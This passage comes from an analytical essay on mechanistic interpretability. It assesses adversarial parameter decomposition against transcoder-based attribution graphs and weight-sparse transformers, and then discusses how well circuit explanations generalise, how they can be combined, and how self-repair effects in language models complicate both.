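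It also creates work, because someone has to check the results. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) encourage contestants to use language models, but ask them to label any model-generated explanation they have not validated. The amount of checking needed depends on the claim. If an AI system proposes a circuit that supposedly reproduces a model's answer to one prompt, an auditor can test it by running the model once with everything outside the circuit removed, even if the circuit was very hard to find. No such quick check is known for a claim about every possible prompt, so an auditor would need a proof, a sample or some reason to trust the system that made the claim.

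## A full assessment of one method: adversarial parameter decomposition

Applying all the criteria to one method makes it easier to see how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in April 2026. It is a good candidate because they report results on most of the criteria, including several that count against it. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, which argues in its own summary that reading a model's activations doesn't explain the computations that produced them.

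VPD therefore starts from the weights. Its first predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced the idea of splitting the weights into parts that add up to the original, only a few of which are needed for any given input. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition, reduced the computation required by using simpler parts and testing them with random ablations. Both teams worked mostly on toy models.

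### Splitting a matrix into subcomponents

VPD writes every weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, which the paper calls subcomponents, plus a leftover Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent has rank one, meaning it measures how much of the input lies along a single "read" direction v and writes that amount along a single "write" direction u.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. One subcomponent reads the sum of the inputs and adds twice that sum to the first output. Another reads the difference between the inputs and adds it to the second output. For the input (3, 1), the sum is 4 and the difference is 2, so the layer outputs (8, 2). For the input (2, 2), the difference is 0, so we could remove the difference subcomponent without changing the output. VPD looks for subcomponents that can be removed in this way on most inputs.

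A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training keeps it small.

### Deciding which subcomponents an input needs

A separate network uses the model's activations to give each subcomponent a causal importance g at every position in the text. A value of 0 means that removing some or all of the subcomponent should not affect the output at that position, and a value of 1 means that the model needs all of it there.

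To test these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, which can be anything from g to 1:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.65. If g is 0, any mask is allowed. The leftover Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model has to work without it.

Nobody could try every combination of masks for thousands of subcomponents, so VPD samples them in two ways. Stochastic sampling picks each r at random. Adversarial sampling starts from some values of r and changes them in small steps, following the gradient, to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the helper network to reduce the sum of five terms:

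- **Adversarial error** (weight 0.5): how far the output moves from the original model's under adversarial masks.
- **Stochastic error** (weight 0.5): the same under random masks.
- **Importance** (weight 0.0002): the sum of the importance values, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, an importance of 0.5 costs 0.76, so calling a subcomponent half-needed saves little.
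- **Frequency** (weight 0.0001): an extra charge that rises slightly faster than the number of positions where a subcomponent is needed.
- **Leftover** (weight 10 million): the average squared entry of Δ.

The frequency term is needed because one rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs on different inputs, and the importance term does not favour separating them. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at 1,000 positions, its frequency penalty is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. If two subcomponents each have an importance of 1 at 500 of those positions instead, their combined penalty is about 8,970, so training favours the split.

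### Why a lookup table fails the test

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to explain why the method needs so many masks. Suppose someone "explains" a network by inventing a separate set of weights for each training text. Each set reproduces the network's output on its own text, and she declares it the only set needed for that text. She then adds one more set, which isn't needed for any text, so that all the sets sum to the original weights.

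This explanation is a lookup table that she could have built without looking inside the network, and she can't use it to predict anything about a new text. It still looks excellent because its parts add up to the network, only one part is needed for each text, and keeping only that part gives exactly the right output.

For example, a network might have a single weight that multiplies its input by 2, and three training inputs. The lookup table splits this weight into three parts of 2, one for each input, and a leftover part of −4, so the total is 2. On the first input, keeping only that input's part gives the correct weight. But if the other parts don't matter there, it should also be safe to keep another input's part, and that makes the weight 4. Depending on the masks, the weight can be anything from −2 to 6. The table therefore fails if the unneeded parts must be removable in any combination,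 not just all together.

This requirement also catches the cancelling pair, A and B, which look irrelevant when removed together. Under VPD, they can count as unimportant only if removing B while keeping A is also harmless. It isn't, so both must count as important.

The requirement gives a condition under which explanations of single inputs can be combined. Attribution graphs had no such condition. Let S₁ be the subcomponents needed on one text and S₂ those needed on another. If the network keeps everything in S₁ and S₂ and nothing else, it should still give nearly its original output on both texts. Researchers could then separately explain how the network handles pronouns and closing brackets, merge the two explanations, and keep adding others until they had covered the whole network. This works only to the extent that the trained subcomponents meet the requirement.

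### How much searching it survives

To check, Bushnaq and colleagues ran new adversarial searches on the finished decomposition. They measured the damage as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and grows as those probabilities diverge.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
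| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the original model gives a typical token about 2.3 times the probability that the masked model does. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is much worse than random guessing. The masks in these tests affect only subcomponents that the helper network had marked as wholly or partly unneeded.

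The team replies that complete robustness would not be desirable. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. With all of them in place, the shifts cancel. Random masks leave a typical error of about 0.3. But a search that keeps every upward shift and removes every downward one produces an error of 5, although no researcher would choose that combination by chance. To withstand this search, a decomposition would have to count all 100 as important, which would make the explanation much longer for little benefit.

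I think this is a good reason to accept an imperfect score, but not one as bad as 40.2. The researchers had already made the search use the same masks on all 128 passages in the batch, to stop it from exploiting noise in any single passage. Damage that remains is therefore more likely to come from a systematic flaw. The researchers suspect that much higher robustness is achievable, and they say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough.

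Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging the decomposition by the ablations people would realistically perform. The most relevant one follows from the condition for combining explanations. A researcher could take the subcomponents needed for 2, 10 and then 100 randomly chosen prompts, keep only their union, and measure how much the output on each prompt changes. If the outputs stay close to the originals with 100 prompts, the failures at 320 steps matter less. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

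### Six subcomponents or 150

The strongest evidence for adversarial ablation comes from a test on the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that produces this prediction. They found a set of six that could produce it alone, but needed 150 when the set also had to produce it under random and adversarial masks on all the other subcomponents.

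| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", set of 6 | Probability of "her", set of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six form two paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next word through an attention layer, and the other recognises "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. The set also works for "The lady lost her crown." It would have passed most of the circuit tests in the section on correctness.

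However, the six subcomponents assign a higher probability to the predicted word than the full model does, so they must leave out whatever lowers that probability in the full model. The team concludes that the six subcomponents don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words.

Results on a second prompt partly answer the objection that adversarial masks create a network that never runs in practice, so its failures reveal little about the real one. The model reads "< u , v" and has to close the bracket. When the researchers removed the second attention layer's outputs at the last position of the intact model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they did the same in the pruned set for this prompt, with adversarial masks on everything outside the set, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result for the real model. With everything outside the set removed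 instead, as in the usual test, the probability stayed at about 1, which made the layer look irrelevant even though the real model depended on it.

In their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues say that such results cast some doubt on the subnetworks that other methods find. That doubt clearly applies to the pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers, because Drori's pruning produced a circuit for a nonsense rule.

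The larger set still omits something, because under adversarial masks it gives "her" a lower probability than the intact model does, even though the search for those masks took only four steps. The team also did not try to understand all 150 members, but explained only the two strongest paths, which are nearly the same as the six subcomponents that failed.

### Changing the model by hand

Someone who understands a weight should be able to predict the effect of editing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of the six with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

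They compared this with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. They looked at how much each method changed the model's other predictions for a given success rate on emoticons.

| Comparison | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

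With enough examples, ordinary fine-tuning works better. The edit is still a useful test of the explanation, because the researchers worked out the change from what they thought the subcomponent did rather than training it. But it is only one test, and they say they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a case study from a hackathon, used the same model and subcomponents but trained some of the subcomponents instead of editing them by hand. Results improved immediately when its author switched to the single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This is weak evidence, but it comes from outside the original paper and supports the same conclusion.

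### From graphs to algorithms

VPD only partly meets Olah's first requirement, which is to give an algorithm. Its subcomponents are pieces of the model's actual weights, whereas a transcoder's features belong to a substitute for those weights. But to explain a prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs, in which the strength of a link is a gradient multiplied by the source's activation and its importance. A link might show how much "princess" pushed up "her" on one prompt, but not the rule for working out the effect if "princess" had been half as active.

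The team acknowledges that nobody can compute the model's output from one of these graphs without running the model, so they are not yet computational graphs and the explanations are incomplete. The gradients can also be misleading. When an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing that word's influence would have a large effect.

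Most of the missing rules concern what happens at the neurons. Each neuron adds up contributions from many subcomponents and then applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on all the others. In a preliminary check, most pairs of subcomponents overlapped little at the neurons, which would keep the rules short. The team calls its overlap measure crude, and the measure does not show how much an interaction affects the output.

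### Does it really assume less?

Bushnaq and colleagues claim that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions about the form of a network's computation than transcoders do. A transcoder has a much wider layer than the one it replaces and often a different kind of nonlinearity, so it can compute things the original layer can't. With VPD, every combination of subcomponents is a set of weights for the original architecture. VPD also needs no list of concepts or tasks, so it makes no assumption about the content of the computation.

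The loss contains the method's assumptions about form. The importance term assumes that each input needs few subcomponents, and the team assumes that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. The rank-one rule assumes that mechanisms are made of single read and write directions. The frequency term assumes that a part needed on fewer inputs is simpler. The team calls the rank-one rule and the frequency term proxies for simplicity and has no reason to think they are the best ones.

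The rank-one rule does less harm than it might seem to. A sparse dictionary tends to split the circle of weekdays into seven separate entries. If VPD did the same and marked only Tuesday's subcomponent as needed on Tuesdays, the masks would sometimes leave the other six on, making the output too large and pointing it in the wrong direction. Two subcomponents that span the circle avoid this problem.

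A mechanism with several directions, or one that spans several matrices, still appears as separate subcomponents. The paper includes a program that groups these afterwards, based on how often they are necessary at the same position. It can't group parts of one mechanism that work at different positions, as those of attention mechanisms often do. The team rarely used the program.

Researchers should be able to tell from a method's output if its assumptions are wrong, and VPD does fairly well here. If a network needed most of its parts on every input, training would produce either many high importance values or a large error, both of which researchers could see. They can also check whether the number of subcomponents in use depends on how many they allow. In four runs, the team varied the allowance from half to four times the usual number, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.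 With transcoders, the number of features in use rose roughly in step with the size of the dictionary. When the team compared a transcoder with about 4,000 features to one with about 32,000, 57% of the smaller one's features had more than one match in the larger. For VPD's smallest and largest runs, the figure was 2.7%.

Different random seeds produce a similar number of subcomponents, but not the same ones. The team repeated the decomposition with different seeds and matched each direction with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders reached 0.61. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, as Méloux and colleagues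 found for tiny networks. Even if they are right, anyone who claims to have found "the subcomponent for emoticons" should first check that other seeds produce one too.

The method also assumes that its helper network correctly identifies which subcomponents matter on each text. From the sizes in the appendix, I estimate that this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has explained how it identifies them. Ablations can check its outputs on texts like those it was trained on, but an auditor can't assume that it will be right on a prompt unlike them. The paper also doesn't report a run on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the tidy structure comes from the text.

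### An ordinary network, but a small one

VPD passes the test for standard networks more easily than most weight-based methods. The model is an ordinary four-layer transformer with standard attention and a common activation function. The team trained it in the usual way on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and changed nothing to make it easier to interpret. A judge therefore doesn't have to make an exception for an unusual model or argue that findings from it would carry over to standard ones.

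The model has only 67 million parameters, roughly half as many as GPT-2 small, and reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues were struck by how many of its subcomponents help to close brackets, and they suggest that this may be one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well. A method that works on grammar and punctuation could still fail on planning or deception, which this model is too small to exhibit. In LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast of forum posts, the team claims that the approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but this is still a prediction.

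### Three answers to "how much?"

VPD split all 24 weight matrices inside the model's four layers, six in each. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into activations and activations back into predictions. The table holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, so the decomposition covers roughly 42% of them. The omission matters less than its size suggests, because the table only gives each token a direction, but the decomposition doesn't explain those directions.

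The team allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, the model needs 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%, at each position in a text. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to specify, so 205 of them take between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the 28 million weights in the layers. All 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million. VPD therefore gives a short description of what the model uses on one input, but its description of the whole model is not clearly shorter than the weights themselves.

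The researchers also report pretraining compute recovered, the share of the original training after which the model performed as well as the substitute does. They give several values, which measure different things.

| What stays in the model | Loss (original 2.71) | Compute recovered | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subcomponent in full | 2.72 | 82.4% | Do the subcomponents add up to the network? |
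| Needed subcomponents, with random masks on the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% | Does the network tolerate typical ablations of what it doesn't need? |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | Are the needed subcomponents enough by themselves? |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | Are they enough without the doubtful ones? |

The relevant range for coverage is 8% to 12%, because it measures the short explanation that a person would read. The 82.4% doesn't measure whether VPD divided the network in the right places, since splitting every matrix into its individual weights would score 100%.

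That range looks similar to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The comparison favours VPD in one respect, because VPD replaces the matrices in every layer at once, while Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at only one layer. But GPT-4 is a much larger model, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes the two models used their training compute about as efficiently as each other. Bushnaq and colleagues also used checkpoints from their own training run, which tends to raise the score.

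VPD improves coverage most clearly in attention. In the model's second layer, the team found 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, so the attention scores there come mainly from 720 possible pairs, which researchers can study separately. For example, one query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they make "is" attend to an earlier "it", sometimes an unrelated one in a previous sentence. Most of these subcomponents have weight in several attention heads. Removing a single query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

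The decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents, but far fewer have an explanation. A language model wrote a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often, after seeing up to 30 examples. The researchers noticed that several labels missed the point, and in one the model wrote that there was no clear pattern. In a separate test, a language model had to pick out the one text in five that didn't activate a given subcomponent. When the team ignored importance values below 0.1, the model did about as well as it did with ordinary transcoder features. People have traced only a few behaviours by hand.

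### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, using either VPD or transcoders, and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting the parts. But the test favoured VPD because it measured the model's final output. They had trained VPD to match that output, and the transcoders to match each layer's activations.

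They therefore trained new transcoders to match the output too. In training, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or the slightly wrong activations that result from replacing the earlier layers. The table shows the results when the researchers tested each version with both kinds of input.

| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested the other way |
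|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on slightly wrong activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its clear advantage when the transcoders are tested the way they were trained, because the best of them then match or beat it. VPD is still more stable. The transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors, so they failed when those errors changed, whereas VPD was trained with many combinations of missing parts. This stability is evidence for faithfulness, because a part that really imitates its layer should work in either setting.

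The transcoders were also trained on less text than VPD, 500 million tokens compared with about 13 billion. More text might have improved them, so even the matched comparison doesn't settle which method is more accurate.

### What it costs

The appendices give the number of training steps and the size of the helper network but not processor-hours, so the compute can only be roughly estimated. Training ran for 400,000 steps, each on 64 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of 13.1 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the helper network alone takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly twice the 2 × 10^19 used to train the original model on 52 billion tokens.

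So decomposing the model took at least twice as much compute as training it, and probably more, because each step also includes several passes for the adversarial search. The absolute amount is small, since an H100 processor at 40% of its top speed could do the helper network's share in a little over a day. But if the ratio stayed the same for a frontier model, decomposing it would take more compute than training it.

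Nobody knows whether the ratio would stay the same for larger models. It could fall if they need fewer tokens per parameter to decompose, or if someone finds a smaller helper network that works as well. It could also rise, since Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger helper networks and say deeper models may need more steps of adversarial search. They list six settings that usually need adjusting for each new model, three of them extensively, and every failed attempt requires another run. Besides toy networks, they describe decomposing only one other language model, a two-layer one trained on simple stories, so there is no scaling trend from which to predict how much compute a larger model would need.

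No one knows how the number of subcomponents, or the work of understanding them, grows with model size. The number of possible combinations of ablations grows exponentially with the number of subcomponents. The adversarial search avoids trying them all, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one. A larger model has more unneeded subcomponents to combine, so the same number of search steps may be a weaker test.

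The team suggests decomposing a model on only one kind of text, which might take much less compute. An auditor who already suspected a problem with the model's refusals, for example, could use this to study them.

### The scores side by side

In the table, "good" means the evidence so far meets the requirement, "partial" means it meets some of the requirement, and "poor" means it mostly counts against the method. The attribution graphs are the transcoder-based ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

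| Criterion | Adversarial parameter decomposition | Attribution graphs | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps parameters to algorithms | Partial: the parts are pieces of the real weights, but nobody can run the graphs that connect them | Partial: the graphs show steps from prompt to answer, but through a substitute's features and with attention frozen | Good: people can follow some circuits connection by connection |
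| Rigour | Partial: the decomposition roughly survives 20 steps of adversarial search but collapses by 160 | Partial: swapping features in the real model confirmed some steps, but transcoders can skip steps | Partial: a circuit correctly predicted a failure on long lists, but pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use |
| Few built-in assumptions | Partial: it needs no list of tasks, but it assumes sparse use and rank-one parts, which change with the seed | Poor: it assumes sparse, linear features and replaces layers with wider ones of another kind | Poor: training forces the sparsity, and researchers choose the tasks |
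| Standard networks | Good: the model is an ordinary transformer, though a very small one | Good: researchers used a commercial model | Poor: the networks need 100 to 1,000 times the compute, and only small tests link them to ordinary ones |
| Path to full understanding | Partial: it covers attention and has a rule for combining explanations, but the needed parts recover only 8–12% of compute | Poor: about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying results, and graphs for single prompts are hard to combine | Poor: researchers studied 20 simple tasks and struggled to keep larger models interpretable |
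| Cost | Unknown: one small model took at least twice its training compute, and there is no scaling curve | Partial: training works on a commercial model, but people must read and group features for every prompt | Poor: the networks are very expensive to train and run, and each circuit took about a day of work |

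## Choosing between rigour on a part and coverage of the whole

Of the three methods just compared, weight-sparse transformers gave some of the clearest algorithms, but only for simple tasks. Attribution graphs were used on a commercial model and many kinds of prompt, but gave a less rigorous account of each. Olah's list supports both choices. In his second requirement he prefers rigorous understanding of a narrow part, and in his fifth he asks for a plausible path to the whole, but he doesn't say how much of one to give up for the other.

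In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes an approach that would achieve both rigour and coverage. Researchers start with tiny portions of a network and rigorously build up to larger ones. This works only if the explanations of the portions still hold when researchers combine them.

### The case for starting narrow

Small errors do more damage when later work relies on them. Suppose a quick explanation of a circuit has a 60% chance of being right and a rigorously tested one has a 95% chance. If an account of a larger computation relies on five explanations whose errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 8% for quick explanations and 77% for tested ones.

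Each explained part also makes its neighbours easier to explain. In InceptionV1, one neuron detects a dog's head facing right and a later neuron detects a head joined to a neck. The grid of weights between them makes sense only once we know what both neurons detect. The weights are positive on the side where the head should be.

Features also recur across models, as the curve circuit did in a vision transformer, so researchers who study a new model already have some idea what to look for. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah adds that studying a single circuit is a low-risk project for newcomers because they can reliably find something interesting.

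Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, commented under that text in 2021 that he was very excited about interpretability, though he had not worked on it. He was especially excited about work on small parts of models that doesn't worry too much about scale. He thought interpretability could provide compelling warnings about future risks, noted that many concrete alignment plans depend on it, and expected it to help in ways nobody could predict.

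One well-tested example is enough for a warning, so Christiano's first reason doesn't depend on explaining a whole model, but Olah's plan does. He admits that reaching full understanding one feature at a time assumes that people can understand every feature, and that this assumption "is doing a lot of work".

### The case for starting broad

Researchers tend to choose parts of a network that they expect to understand. That is sensible for a first attempt, but it makes their success rate a poor guide to the rest of the network. If they pick ten circuits because the tasks look simple, and explain nine of them, they have learned little about the circuits they avoided.

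Safety questions often concern the circuits that researchers avoided. Much of a language model's performance comes from grammar and common phrases, which GPT-2 small already handles. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, one participant roughly estimates that an explanation which recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore recover 90% of GPT-4's performance and cover only abilities that raise no safety concerns.

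One participant in the dialogue replies that an explanation can be useful if it gets the gist of something important. Much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that matters for safety may lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. This is a good answer if they know where to look. The same participant is still pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive, which might require a standard of 99.9%.

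Narrow work has the most trouble supporting claims of absence. An auditor can show that a model has a mechanism by finding one circuit, but has to check every place the mechanism could be to rule it out. In the debate *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie points out that the explanation of how GPT-2 chooses between "John" and "Mary" is already huge, yet doesn't cover how the model knows that a person's name should come next. Bushnaq replies that such explanations are unwieldy because researchers have divided the model in the wrong places. He expects a better division to give parts that hardly affect one another, so that people could understand each part alone.

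Anthropic's circuit tracing shows what researchers can gain by giving up some rigour. Its substitute for the MLP layers is inexact and leaves attention unexplained, but it let the team propose mechanisms for addition, factual recall and refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team then tested some of these mechanisms with narrower experiments on the original model, as it did with the Texas features. Researchers can thus use a broad method to find candidate mechanisms and narrow experiments to check them. But each graph explains only one prompt, so covering the whole model this way depends on whether partial explanations can be combined.

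### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

An explanation may fail when the inputs change even slightly. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test on a large model, Chinchilla. This language model has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small, where researchers had traced the circuit for "Mary" and "John".

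The researchers chose multiple-choice questions and studied how the model gets from identifying the right answer to outputting its letter. Chinchilla picked the right letter 68% of the time on a standard test, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the rate of guessing. To make the circuit easier to find, they used only six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well.

The model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for 5,200 parts in all. Lieberum and colleagues first measured each part's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the score of the right letter. 45 parts (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer.

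Some of the heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. The researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the questions.

| Change to the questions | How the three-dimensional account did |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introductory sentence | As well as before |
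| Random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D | It recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 in place of letters | No useful test, because Chinchilla itself did badly |

So the account, which lost nothing on ordinary questions, was at best half right after a change of labels that a person would hardly notice. The heads seem to use both a general feature for position in a list and a specific one for the letters A to D. The researchers wrote the algorithm as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names were only roughly correct. They doubted that the pseudocode captured enough detail to predict what the heads do with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

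They also did not explain how the model knows the answer, since they studied mainly the end of the circuit. The study does show that the tools of 2023 could find the relevant parts of a much larger model, but working out what those parts do on a broader range of inputs was harder.

### Newer tests on broader data

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made this kind of test systematic. They varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four common tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and checked whether it worked on the others. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

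| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between "Mary" and "John" | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The total depends heavily on the box task, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The circuits for repeated sequences always transferred. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts, where 1 means that it matches the full model, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

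Finding the circuit on a broader set of prompts from the start doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed equal proportions of prompts from addition and the task about boxes, then searched for a single circuit in Llama. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found on each task separately. Yet the separate circuits did not work on each other's tasks, and 98% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in one or both of them. The search had merged two mechanisms into one list of parts, which could not be seen from the score. A judge should therefore ask for separate scores on each kind of input and a test of whether a circuit found on one kind works on another.

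Some narrow explanations do better. One example from the online dialogue is a head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression, meaning it lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing tested this account on the full range of text the model was trained on. Restricting the head to roughly this behaviour preserved 77% of its effect on the loss, although a more specific version of the account preserved only 30% to 40%.

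Even an incomplete circuit can help predict failures on new inputs. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) starts from the circuit a model uses for sums written in digits and checks whether the model also uses it for problems written in words. The model almost always gets the answer wrong when it doesn't use the circuit, and can still get it wrong when it does, so the circuit seems to be necessary but not sufficient for solving word problems.

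### Backups that appear after damage

Explanations of separate parts can also fail to combine into an explanation of the whole network, because when a researcher removes one part, later parts may change what they do and make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this in language models recalling facts.

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score of the right answer. When a researcher removes it, later heads add 1.5 more than they did before, so the score falls by only 0.5. If she ranks parts by how far the score falls when each is removed, this head will rank below one that adds 1 and has no backup. The extra 1.5 appears only in the damaged network, so an explanation that includes it describes something the intact model doesn't do on that input.

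*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across model families and sizes on ordinary text, so it isn't limited to a few chosen tasks. The repair is usually imperfect, so removing a head still has a small effect. Lieberum and colleagues suspected backup behaviour in Chinchilla too. The two parts with the largest direct effects mattered much less when the researchers intervened on them, and they had no satisfying explanation for this.

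A researcher can partly deal with compensation between parts of a network by reporting both how much a part contributes directly and how much the output changes when she removes it. A large gap between the two is a reason to look for backups or other routes through the network. She then needs to explain the part together with whatever compensates for it, so the smallest piece she can study alone is larger than it first appeared.

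### Parts that serve many tasks

A part that contributes to many tasks poses a different problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that ranked among the 10% most important in at least half of the task's examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers, and once with single neurons.

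| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses from removal of its own circuit, compared with other tasks' circuits (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits found among heads and layers are stable but hardly specific to their tasks. On average, removing another task's circuit harms a task about as much as removing its own. Li and Subramani found an exception when they removed only the parts of the addition circuit that were not shared with another task's circuit. Addition then lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. Neurons are much more specific, but few recur from one example to the next. A researcher can therefore explain a few large parts that do many jobs, or many small parts that each cover little.

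A second method of scoring the parts showed the same contrast but often picked different parts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Combining circuits from different studies is risky when the choice of method changes the result more than the choice of task does.

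One explanation of a shared part can cover several tasks only if the part does the same job in each. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP layers that plausibly do general work. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) compared the task about Mary and John in four languages. The model reused many of the same components, but the signals passed between them were often specific to one language.

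### Interactions between circuits

If two circuits use the same neurons, the output of one may depend on what the other is doing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training discourages such interactions between unrelated circuits because they would cause mistakes. For example, a model that looks up the city of the Eiffel Tower in the same layer where it adds months does better if neither computation disturbs the other. They expect exceptions among related parts, such as those that close brackets, and among parts that are active on nearly every input. If they are right, researchers would have to study some clusters of circuits as a whole but could study most circuits separately.

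This argument covers unrelated circuits. But many abilities combine related circuits, and combining them may require additional mechanisms. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. A simple task was to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and q. A composite task was to prove "(p and q) or r" with no proof of r, so the model had to choose the left side and then prove it as before.

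They looked for "bridge" nodes, which belong to the composite task's circuit but to none of the circuits for the simple tasks it combines. In the models that gained most from further training on composite proofs, bridge nodes made up 34% of the composite circuits under one training set and 16% under another. One sparse model scored at least 97.5% on each of the five composite tasks, but removing all its bridge nodes reduced its accuracy to between 29.5% and 94%. Its accuracy on the simple tasks stayed above 99%.

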